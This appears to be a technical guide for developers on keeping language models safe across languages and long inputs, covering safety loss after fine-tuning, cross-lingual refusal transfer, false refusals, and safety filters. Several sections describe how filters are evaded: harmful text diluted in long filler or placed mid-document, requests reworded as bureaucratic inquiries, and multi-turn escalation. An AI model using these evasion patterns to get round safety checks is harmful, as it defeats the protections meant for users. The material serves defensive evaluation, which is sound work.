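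In *HyperSafe* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised models' average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so training few parameters does not guarantee safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that training on mathematics, sentiment classification or code also raised the violation rates of two older models. It treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one.

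The evidence on new languages is more limited. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on harmless instructions in Newari, a language of Nepal, or in invented languages. The resulting models gave unsafe answers to 28 to 44 of 100 harmful prompts in English, and to 44 to 67 in the new language. The results don't include the original model's score on these prompts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The high English figures are still a good reason to repeat the English tests after adding any language.

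No published study appears to have isolated the effect of extending the context window on safety. A developer can test this on its own model by keeping a copy from before the extension. Before any new safety training, it can give both versions the same short harmful and harmless prompts. If the extended version does worse than the copy, the extension or the data used for it is responsible.

The simplest protection is to include safety examples in every later round of training. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that this limits the loss of safety. It also analyses a second approach, keeping the model's parameters close to their earlier values. In its theory, the trade-off between safety and capability improves when the prompts in the safety data and the capability data overlap less. This makes sense because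 a model can't fully satisfy two sets of examples that call for different answers to similar requests.

### Every language or transfer from a few

Safety data in every language is expensive, so developers will want to know how far they can rely on safety training in one language carrying over to others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared this transfer with training in every language, using 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other people had removed the refusal mechanism. They used DPO to restore it with 2,889 pairs per language, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The table shows average violation rates in percent on 1,400 test prompts per language. The researchers count English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource and the other six as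 low-resource.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

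The larger model clearly did best when trained on all 12 languages. Its violation rate in Slovenian was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in every language. However, the full set contained 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. A fairer test would have used 2,889 pairs in total, divided among the languages.

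For the 8B model, training in English alone worked better in the low-resource languages than training in all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the full set as best for both models, but their figures don't support that for the 8B model. English-only training also made the 8B model much less likely to answer in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always answered in the right language.

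The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. After training in English, its violation rate was 6% in Latvian. After training in Latvian, it was 8% in Latvian and 35% in English. Training in English therefore worked at least as well for Latvian as training in Latvian did, but training in Latvian transferred poorly to English. Ivanova found a similar asymmetry between the English refusal direction and those from Bashkir and Tajik.

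These models had learned to refuse before someone removed their refusal mechanism, so the new training may have revived something that the languages already shared. If so, transfer would be harder in a model that had never learned to refuse in those languages. The experiment also didn't measure false refusals, even though every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal.

Training in several languages also provides evidence of transfer. *How I Aligned Your Model* used training data in 44 languages, and safety improved almost as much in languages outside the training set as in those within it. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) left out one language at a time when training Gemma 2 9B. Average violation rates in the omitted languages fell from 3.7% to 0.7% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 3.9% on another.

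Transfer is useful but too uneven to rely on without testing. A developer adding ten languages could collect safety data in four or five that differ in family and script, train on them together, test all ten, and spend the rest of its budget on the languages where the model still does badly. Each language should have some borderline examples from the start, because there is less evidence of transfer for a model's judgement about harmless requests than for its refusals.

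### Changing the data, the objective or the model's internals

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and sorts the methods into three families: data adaptation, objective optimisation and mechanistic alignment. The studies used different models and tests, so their figures don't show which family is best.

Data adaptation means making better examples in the target language. In one study of Hindi, 40,000 translated examples that passed a quality filter worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. This agrees with Meta's view that quality matters more than quantity, and is encouraging for a developer with few native-speaking reviewers.

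Objective optimisation changes what the training rewards. One method, MPO, makes the gap between safe and unsafe answers more similar across languages. Another encourages a model to represent the same prompt similarly in every language, so the training needs no written answers in the new languages. Training a model to copy a stronger model's refusals is also objective optimisation, but it can make the model less safe. In one study it raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points because some of the stronger model's refusals were ambiguous. Removing those refusals from the training data reduced the damage.

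Mechanistic alignment changes selected parts of the model. Some of these methods edit a small number of weights directly, and others copy whole layers from a safer model. Miao and colleagues' method is a recent example. They looked for "safety pathways", which are chains of neurons (individual units in the network) that help to produce refusals, in four steps:

1. They scored how much each neuron contributed to refusing 802 harmful prompts, and discarded those that also ranked highly on 1,000 ordinary ones.
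2. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers that tended to activate together on harmful prompts, or where changing one altered the next.
3. They compared the pathways in English with those in nine other languages to find the shared ones.
4. They trained only the parameters in the English pathways, which include the shared ones, on English safety examples and translations of them.

To check that the shared pathways mattered, they replaced the pathways' activations with average values from harmless prompts. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's violation rate from 31% to 53%, while doing the same to an equally large random set had almost no effect. The table shows the model's average violation rates in percent after different kinds of training, in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

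| Method | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.6 | 25.0 |
| DPO | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| MPO | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Training shared safety neurons | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Training safety pathways | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The pathway method changed only 0.71% of Llama's parameters and left its scores on mathematics and general knowledge nearly unchanged. But safety still varied widely by language. On MultiJail, the violation rate was 10.8% in Bengali and 1.3% in English.

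The choice of pathways looks less important for Llama in a second comparison, which used MultiJail and a different set of languages. Llama's violation rate fell from 31.9% to 5.0% with the chosen pathways, 9.0% with random pathways and 5.9% with LoRA. The results for Qwen3 8B support the method much more strongly, because its rate fell from 28.1% to 8.3% with the chosen pathways and stayed above 24% with every alternative.

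Ordinary fine-tuning also did far better in the second comparison than in the first, with a rate of 0.7% on AdvBench-x instead of 10.6%. The change of languages alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the details of the training probably matter as much as the choice of method. A developer without interpretability specialists could reasonably start with LoRA and good multilingual data, then try the pathway method if that fails. The developer would also need to compare false refusals, which these tables don't include.

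### Safety examples with long inputs

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs*, made a safety training set of about 17,000 long inputs, averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a safe answer. Some examples have a harmless context but a harmful or misleading question. In others, part or all of the context is harmful. This dataset is separate from the LongSafety benchmark by Lu and colleagues.

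The researchers trained six open models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and tested them with multiple-choice questions about long texts. The share of safe choices rose in all six, with the smallest gain in Llama 3.2 3B (48.8% to 52.2%) and the largest in Qwen2.5 7B (51.4% to 66.5%). Most of the improvement came in the first 400 training steps, which used 3,200 examples at eight per step, so a developer may not need a very large training set.

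To test whether the examples had to be long, Huang and colleagues made a short version with the same questions and answers but without the long contexts. They combined each version with general long-context training data unrelated to safety.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, safe choices (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, safe choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF (existing short safety data) + general long data | 44.7 | 52.3 |
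| Short version + general long data | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Long version + general long data | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The researchers conclude that short safety data and general long-context data cannot replace long safety data. Long safety data did work better, but short safety data produced more than 60% of the gain in both models, so much of the benefit came from having suitable questions and answers. Short examples take far less work to write and check, and far less compute to train on, so a developer could use many of them and add a smaller number of long ones.

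The evidence for much longer inputs is weaker. When Huang and colleagues raised the limit on test inputs to 128,000 tokens, training improved Qwen's score from 49.6% to 64.6% but Llama's only from 49.3% to 50.7%. The test items average about 42,000 tokens, so many of them must have been far below the limit.

Multiple-choice questions also don't show what a model would write by itself, and the benchmark doesn't measure false refusals. That omission matters because long inputs make some models refuse more and others less, as Hadeliya and colleagues found. A model that refuses more could become almost useless after training that rewarded only caution. Safety training data with long inputs should therefore include harmless questions about alarming documents, such as a request to summarise a court judgment in a murder case.

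### When false refusals rise

Once a model refuses nearly everything harmful, training it on more refusals can make it reject more harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B complied with 3% of the harmful prompts on one test after training on 256 short refusals, and with 1% after training on 1,024. But the share of harmless, alarming-looking prompts it answered fell from 48% to 24%. When the training answers explained the problem with a request without stating a refusal, the model answered 71% of the harmless prompts with either number of examples, and still complied with only 2% to 3% of the harmful ones.

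Extra safety training can also make reasoning models refuse harmless requests. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both responded safely to every explicit harmful request in a long text, but their false refusal rates were 41.2% and 36.4%, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

*How I Aligned Your Model* documents in detail one such rise and a partial repair. The researchers made training prompts from templates, filling in harmful details for one version and harmless details for another. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then used DPO on pairs of the model's own answers. The table gives percentages, with the first four rows averaged across languages.

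| Measure | Original | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, HarmBench prompts | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Violation rate, WildGuard prompts | 10.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| False refusal rate, HarmBench prompts | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| False refusal rate, WildGuard prompts | 7.4 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| False refusal rate, OR-Bench | 4.6 | 35.7 | 24.8 |
| Score on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 |

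The training prompts came from WildGuard, the only one of the three sets on which fine-tuning didn't raise false refusals. The harmless examples seem to have helped mainly with similar prompts. A developer that tests only on borderline prompts from the same source as its training data could therefore miss most of the increase in false refusals.

Some of those false refusals may have been reasonable. The researchers' model judge rated about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, and human experts accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked in the new dataset. Before adding borderline data, a developer should have native speakers read the refused prompts and remove any that the model should refuse. The 16-point loss in mathematics is harder to justify, and the researchers suggest that their general instruction data may be partly responsible.

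### Adjusting the borderline data

In an invented example, a developer tests its model in Thai on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 borderline prompts, with 200 of each type in each of five harm areas. The violation rate is 12% and the false refusal rate is 9%. In the first round of training, the developer uses 2,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers, most of them in the two areas where the red team found the worst failures, and 560 borderline examples. The violation rate falls to 3%, but the false refusal rate rises to 24%.

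| Harm area | Harmful examples | Borderline, round 1 | False refusals before | False refusals after round 1 | Borderline added in round 2 | False refusals after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and self-harm | 600 | 60 | 10% | 48% | 240 | 14% |
| Sexual content | 500 | 50 | 11% | 35% | 200 | 12% |
| Weapons | 300 | 150 | 8% | 14% | 0 | 13% |
| Fraud | 300 | 150 | 9% | 12% | 0 | 11% |
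| Privacy | 300 | 150 | 7% | 11% | 0 | 10% |
| All | 2,000 | 560 | 9% | 24% | 440 | 12% |

Most of the increase is in the two areas with ten harmful examples for every borderline one. The other three areas have a ratio of two to one. The developer has native speakers write 440 new borderline examples for the first two areas, which brings them to the same ratio as the others. Removing harmful examples at random would have weakened the areas that are working well. The native speakers base the new examples on the kinds of question the model wrongly refused, such as how long to wait between doses of a painkiller, but they don't copy the test prompts.

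The developer then retrains the original model on the new mix. The false refusal rate falls to 12%, and the violation rate rises to 4%. Out of 1,000 prompts of each kind, that is 120 fewer false refusals and ten more violations. A difference of ten could easily be chance, but somebody should still read the new violations. If several give information about suicide methods, the developer shouldn't accept the result, and should add harmful examples that closely resemble the new borderline ones so the model learns the difference.

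Preference training would probably reduce the remaining false refusals better than adding more examples. The developer pairs each of the model's own refusals of borderline training prompts with a helpful answer marked as better. The developer also includes pairs for harmful prompts, with the refusal marked as better, so that the model doesn't learn to comply with every request.

Finally, the developer measures both rates again in English and the model's other languages. If the English false refusal rate has risen from 8% to 11%, the Thai training has probably affected English too, and the next round of training needs more borderline examples in English.

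## Safety filters across languages and input lengths

Retraining rarely brings the violation rate to zero, so many developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs. An input filter can block the user's message before the model answers, but it has to predict what the model will write. An output filter can check the answer itself and withhold it, but only after the model has generated some of the text.

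A developer learns little about a safety filter from the main model passing its own safety tests. If the model refuses every harmful prompt in a Thai safety test, the output filter receives no harmful responses, so the developer can't tell whether it would have caught them. The filter also has its own training data and context window, and it can block harmless messages that the main model would have answered well.

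The developer therefore needs labelled harmful and harmless texts in each language and at each length to run through the filter directly. The tests should measure recall (also called sensitivity), which is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

### Llama Guard 3 in eight languages

Meta built Llama Guard 3 in 2024 from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it on answers from the 405-billion-parameter one. Compared with using no filter, checking both inputs and outputs reduced violations by 86% in English and 51% in Thai. False refusals rose by 102% in English, roughly doubling, and by 39% in Thai.

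Suppose the unfiltered model has a violation rate of 5% and a false refusal rate of 4% in both languages. Meta's percentages would then give these rates:

| Setup | Violations, English | False refusals, English | Violations, Thai | False refusals, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Output filter only | 1.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Both filters | 0.7% | 8.1% | 2.5% | 5.6% |

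In this example, the output filter prevents most of the violations that the two filters prevent together. Adding the input filter in English prevents about six more violations per 1,000 harmful prompts, but causes about 31 more false refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. A developer might accept that trade-off for weapons but not for medical questions, and Llama Guard 3 lets developers turn each category of harm on or off.

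The two filters also tend to miss the same violations. In Thai, the input filter alone cut violations by 43%, the output filter alone by 39%, and the two together by 51%. If their misses were independent, the pair would have cut violations by 65%. The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain the results very well either, since the pair cut violations less in Italian (48%) than in Thai (51%) or Hindi (71%).

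When Meta tested the output filter on labelled answers, the filter missed 6.9% of unsafe answers in English and 19.5% in other languages. Its false alarm rates were similar, at 4.0% and 3.3%.

Yet the output filter removed only 75% of actual violations in English, and 34% to 60% in the other languages. This is probably because the model had already refused the obvious requests, leaving the filter with the harder cases. Recall on a general set of unsafe texts can therefore overstate how much a filter will add to a well-trained model.

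### Multilingual filters since 2025

Newer filters cover more languages and generally do better. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, compared 11 existing filters with two of their own. They used six existing multilingual benchmarks and a new one based on AI regulations and policy documents from 13 jurisdictions. The first column below averages the F1 scores on the existing benchmarks. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe:

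$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect filter scores 1. The other columns come from the new benchmark, for which the researchers wrote plain requests that break a rule, then reworded them as professional or bureaucratic inquiries.

| Filter | Average F1, existing benchmarks | Recall, plain requests | False alarms, plain requests | Recall, reworded requests |
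|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B (the researchers' own) | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

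Two of the six existing benchmarks come from the makers of PolyGuard and Nemotron, so those benchmarks could favour the two filters. Without those benchmarks, PolyGuard and Nemotron still average about 0.75, against 0.64 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but has a lower average, so upgrading to a newer filter doesn't necessarily improve performance.

The comparison on the new benchmark is less fair. Zhao and colleagues trained BabelGuard on data from the same source as the benchmark, and they gave only BabelGuard-7B and gpt-oss-safeguard the rule that applied to each text. The other filters had to detect violations of regional rules without being given those rules. The drop in recall from plain to reworded requests is still a useful warning, because these filters often missed violations that were worded like office correspondence.

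Unlike most filters, gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks it, so a developer can add a local rule without retraining. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested how well the model answered general knowledge questions in a chat in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller version got 81.9% right in Spanish and 52.6% in Yoruba. This gives some reason to expect weaker filtering in Yoruba, but OpenAI notes that the test doesn't directly assess classification under a policy. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

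If most of the Yoruba texts in a multilingual filter's training set are attacks, the filter may learn to treat Yoruba itself as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input filter trained in 46 languages, with harmful and harmless examples balanced across languages to prevent this. The training data also pairs each kind of harmful prompt with harmless prompts that cover the same topic in similar vocabulary. The smaller HaloGuard model averaged an F1 of 0.909 and a false alarm rate of 4.3% on seven benchmarks, but those benchmarks are mainly in English, so the figures can't show whether the balancing worked.

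Few developers can collect data in every language they want to filter. *CREST* (2025) grouped 100 languages into clusters, chose one or two high-resource languages from each and trained a filter on translations into those 13 languages. This relies on safety judgements carrying over within a cluster, and whether they do is as uncertain for filters as for the models themselves. Zhao's benchmark leaves out low-resource languages, as well as Thai and Hindi, so it can't show whether they do in those languages.

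### Fifteen filters on long inputs

Input length is a bigger weakness than language for many filters. Chen and colleagues took short texts labelled safe or unsafe from 17 benchmarks and embedded each one in harmless Wikipedia text, for a total length of 256 to 32,768 words (the upper limit is more than 40,000 tokens). They varied the position of the labelled text and whether the Wikipedia text was on a related subject. They tested 15 filters, counting two of them twice at different strictness settings.

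Average recall fell from 73% at the shortest length to 23% at the longest. The share of safe inputs that the filters passed fell by only 1.3 percentage points. The table gives some of the individual results in percent.

| Filter | Recall, 256 words | Recall, about 4,000 words | Recall, about 32,000 words | Safe inputs passed, about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 79.9 |
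| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 95.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 98.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 98.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 56.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

At the longest input length, ShieldGemma passes every input, including the unsafe ones, so its perfect score on safe inputs is not evidence that it works. About 40% of WildGuard's outputs at that length were not valid verdicts, and the researchers counted these as errors. A product needs a rule for such cases, because software that treats an output with no valid verdict as "safe" will let the text through.

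Llama Guard 3's recall had already fallen to 38% at about 1,000 words, a tiny fraction of the 128,000-token window of the model it was released to protect. The filters also missed more harmful content in the middle of a text than at its ends. The difference was 31 points for inputs of about 16,000 words, so a test that always puts the harmful request last would overstate the filters' recall.

### Dilution or length

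Harmless filler both lengthens the input and dilutes the unsafe text. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of equally long inputs that contained only copies of the unsafe text.

| Input | Recall, 256 words | Recall, about 32,000 words | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Unsafe text repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

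By this comparison, dilution accounts for roughly two-thirds of the loss. Length alone also causes some of it, perhaps because the input nears the limit of what the filter can process. The split is approximate because repetition gives the filter many chances to detect the harm, so the comparison may understate the effect of length.

Two further experiments support the dilution explanation. The researchers examined the internals of six filters and found that the share of attention on the unsafe text fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest diluted inputs. When they hid everything except the unsafe text, recall rose from 48% to 70%. Recall fell to 24% when they instead kept an equal amount of random filler, so shortening the input helps only if it keeps the unsafe text.

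There was also a loss of 33 to 41 points when the filler was computer code, real conversations or Chinese text. But the unsafe texts placed in the Chinese filler came from the same pool as before, so this did not test harmful requests written in Chinese. No comparable results exist for long documents in Thai or Hindi.

### Splitting the input and sharpening attention

If dilution is the main problem, one remedy is to split the input into pieces, run the filter on each and block the input if any piece looks unsafe. This works with any filter, and Chen and colleagues tried it with pieces of 64 to 512 words. They also tried modifying the filter's attention heads, the units that determine which tokens it focuses on. Some heads respond especially strongly to unsafe text, and the researchers made these heads focus more sharply, which requires access to the filter's weights.

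The researchers chose the settings for each remedy based on input length and whether the filter was checking a prompt or an answer. Across six filters and five benchmarks, splitting improved the main score by an average of 21.8 percentage points and sharpening by 12.6. Llama Guard 3 gained 26.4 points from splitting. PolyGuard (−0.1) and Qwen3Guard (+1.8), which already performed well on long inputs, gained almost nothing.

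These gains came with more false alarms. On the main benchmark, the average false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with splitting and to 21.9% with sharpening. Many of the safe texts were deliberately borderline, so ordinary users would see fewer false alarms. But the increase is hard to avoid, because the method keeps every "unsafe" verdict on the full input and adds further checks that can also raise an alarm.

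The effect is easy to calculate. If the false alarm rate for one piece is $f$ and errors are independent, the rate for an input of $n$ pieces is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

| Pieces | 0.1% false alarms per piece | 1% false alarms per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 47% |
| 1,500 | 78% | Nearly 100% |

A document of about 32,000 words splits into 64 pieces of 512 words, and one of a million tokens splits into roughly 1,500. A false alarm rate of 1% may be acceptable for a short message, but over 64 pieces it would block nearly half of all harmless documents. To keep the rate for the whole input at 1%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in 6,400. To be 95% confident that the filter meets that limit, a developer would need to run some 19,000 harmless pieces without a single false alarm.

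The false alarm rate rose from 14.2% with one piece to 34.9% with 64. If the errors were independent, each additional piece of filler would have had about a 0.4% chance of causing a false alarm. Real documents could well cause more false alarms, because the researchers had removed any Wikipedia passage that at least one of a set of filters flagged as unsafe.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. A filter that wrongly flags one page of a murder trial transcript will probably flag others, so false alarms will be concentrated in fewer documents than the formula predicts. This lowers the overall share of documents wrongly flagged, but the filter may repeatedly block the work of lawyers, crime novelists and doctors. A developer should measure false alarms separately for legitimate documents with alarming content.

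A second, more accurate filter can check the pieces that the first one flags. If it clears 90% of the false alarms, the false alarm rate per piece falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 64 pieces falls from 47% to 6.2%. The second filter will also clear some real violations. If each filter independently catches 90% of harmful pieces, the two in sequence catch 81%.

### Harm that crosses the pieces

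Splitting a long document into pieces for a filter can cut a harmful request into two halves that each look harmless. Overlapping the pieces prevents this as long as the overlap is at least as long as the request. With pieces of 512 words and an overlap of 128, each piece starts 384 words after the previous one, so a document that would fill 64 pieces without overlap needs 85. The filter then has to read about a third more text. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces, the false alarm rate for a harmless document of this length rises from 6.2% to about 8%.

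Overlap between pieces doesn't help when the harmful parts are far apart. A user might paste in a long technical manual and ask on the last line how to apply it to an attack. The manual is harmless by itself, and the last line may be too vague for a filter to judge alone. The developer can attach the user's request to every piece, which adds little computation if the request is short. An output filter is a useful second defence because the model's answer brings the scattered material together.

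Attacks that develop over a conversation can also be harder to detect. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for cyberattack requests on conversations that became malicious only over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, missed 13.5% of these attacks and 8.6% of short ones. A much smaller detector, which the researchers selected for further tests, missed 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks and 8.6% of the short ones. Checking each message separately would be even less suited to detecting multi-turn attacks.

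### Cheap filters for very long inputs

A filter that reads a million tokens can need as much compute as the model it protects. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced the compute needed by using probes, which are small classifiers that use the activations the main model has already computed. They trained most of the probes on short inputs and tested them on very long ones. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones consisted of short cyberattack requests placed among code.

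| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that gives relevant tokens more weight | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same weighted probe, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that adds up 20 separate highest scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
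| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging the probe's scores over the whole input almost completely dilutes the signal from a harmful request. Taking the highest scores avoids this but can produce many false alarms, as splitting does, because any of a million tokens can trigger the probe. Averaging over short windows is a good compromise. Training on long inputs worked as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

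The researchers then combined a probe with a full language model, using the probe to classify the clear cases and the language model for the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. It also gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the uncertainty in that result was large. Google has since deployed probes with Gemini. The main tests didn't vary the language, so a developer that copies this design for Thai has to test whether a probe trained on English works there.

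OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its larger safety model examines. Sometimes the larger model runs in parallel with the conversation to avoid delaying the answer, so some harmful text may appear before the system steps in.

Splitting adds computation, but it need not add much delay, because a developer with enough hardware can check all the pieces at once. For inputs of about 32,000 words, Chen's method processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single check, and sharpening processed 1.8 times as many. In a long conversation, the developer can save the verdicts on earlier pieces and check only the new text, with an occasional check of the whole conversation to catch gradual escalation.

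### Translating into English first

A developer can translate everything into English and use a good English filter instead of a multilingual one. The most thorough comparison of the two approaches is *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, which tested them on abusive and hateful comments in 17 languages. Translating first worked better in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on similar comments in that language, and in 3 of 7 when one had.

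The first result somewhat overstates the advantage of translation. For each language, the researchers compared the best of many pairs of translator and English classifier with the best of fewer direct classifiers, which gave translation more chances to do well. When they kept the classifier fixed, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the advantage is probably real. However, the study tested classifiers on rude comments rather than harmful requests to a chatbot, and those classifiers were older and smaller than the multilingual filters of 2026.

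Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translation systems, so it is least dependable where developers most need an alternative to a weak multilingual filter. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* warns of particular problems with dialects and mixed languages, and notes that translation can add or hide toxic content. The filter can't correct these errors because it receives only the translation.

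A translator that is a safety-trained language model may also refuse to translate the worst messages, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the Meta study. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language and improved detection in 11 of the 17, mostly those with more data. A developer using such a translator should make sure that refusals are recognised and the original text is sent to another filter. Otherwise the English filter may receive "I can't translate this" and pass the message as harmless.

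A multilingual filter is cheaper than translating inputs for an English filter, especially when the inputs are long. The multilingual filter can read a document and generate a one-word verdict, but a translator has to generate the whole document in English, and generating a token usually costs several times as much as reading one. Translating a 100,000-token Thai contract before every check would be slow and expensive, and the English version would still need to be split.

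For most products, a multilingual filter is the better default, with translation as a second check on short messages in languages where the developer's tests show it helps. Those tests should compare the two approaches on the same native-written texts, at the same false alarm rate. Otherwise a filter that flags more of everything will appear to have better recall.

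## Comparing the results and deciding on release

After retraining and adding filters, a developer has a violation rate for the old model and one for the new model in each test cell. Some of the new rates will be higher. Before releasing the model, the developer has to work out which increases are real and what to do about them.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even if nothing has changed, two samples of prompts will rarely give exactly the same violation rate. To detect a change from a true rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of harmful prompts needed for each model is about

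$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power).

| Old violation rate | New violation rate | Harmful prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 130 |
| 2% | 6% | 370 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |

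A developer that tests seven languages at five lengths has 35 combinations to test. To detect a rise from 2% to 4% in each one, it needs about 40,000 harmful prompts per model, or about 1,140 per combination, plus a similar number of harmless ones to measure false refusals as precisely. Long inputs make this expensive for outside testers. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, 1,140 inputs of 128,000 tokens would cost about $1,170, and 1,140 inputs of 950,000 tokens about $8,700.

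Many developers will settle for fewer prompts. With 300 per model, the test would miss a doubling from 2% to 4% about 70% of the time, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that nothing changed.

In a very large sample, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 70,000 harmful prompts in English. The model gave harmless responses to 99.18% of them, compared with 99.28% for Opus 4.5. The difference was statistically significant, but Anthropic's reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety when they read the answers. A developer should decide how large a rise in harmful responses would matter before choosing a sample size.

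### Using the same prompts for both models

Giving both models the same prompts usually makes a comparison more precise, because neither model can get an easier set by chance. The invented results below are for 1,000 harmful prompts.

| | New model safe | New model violates |
|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | 950 | 30 |
| Old model violates | 10 | 10 |

The violation rate has risen from 2% to 4%. The 960 prompts on which the models behaved alike give no information about the direction of the change, so McNemar's test uses only the other 40:

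$$z = \frac{30 - 10}{\sqrt{30 + 10}} \approx 3.2$$

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the developer had used two separate sets of prompts and got the same rates, $z$ would have been about 2.6. With this pattern of results, reaching 80% power takes about 780 prompts with pairing and 1,140 without it. The reduction is larger when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, and disappears when their failures are unrelated. Pairing also gives reviewers a list of the 30 prompts where the responses got worse, which is often more useful than the test result.

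Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the developer can also collect several answers to each one. These are worth less than the same number of answers to different prompts. If $m$ prompts get $k$ answers each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

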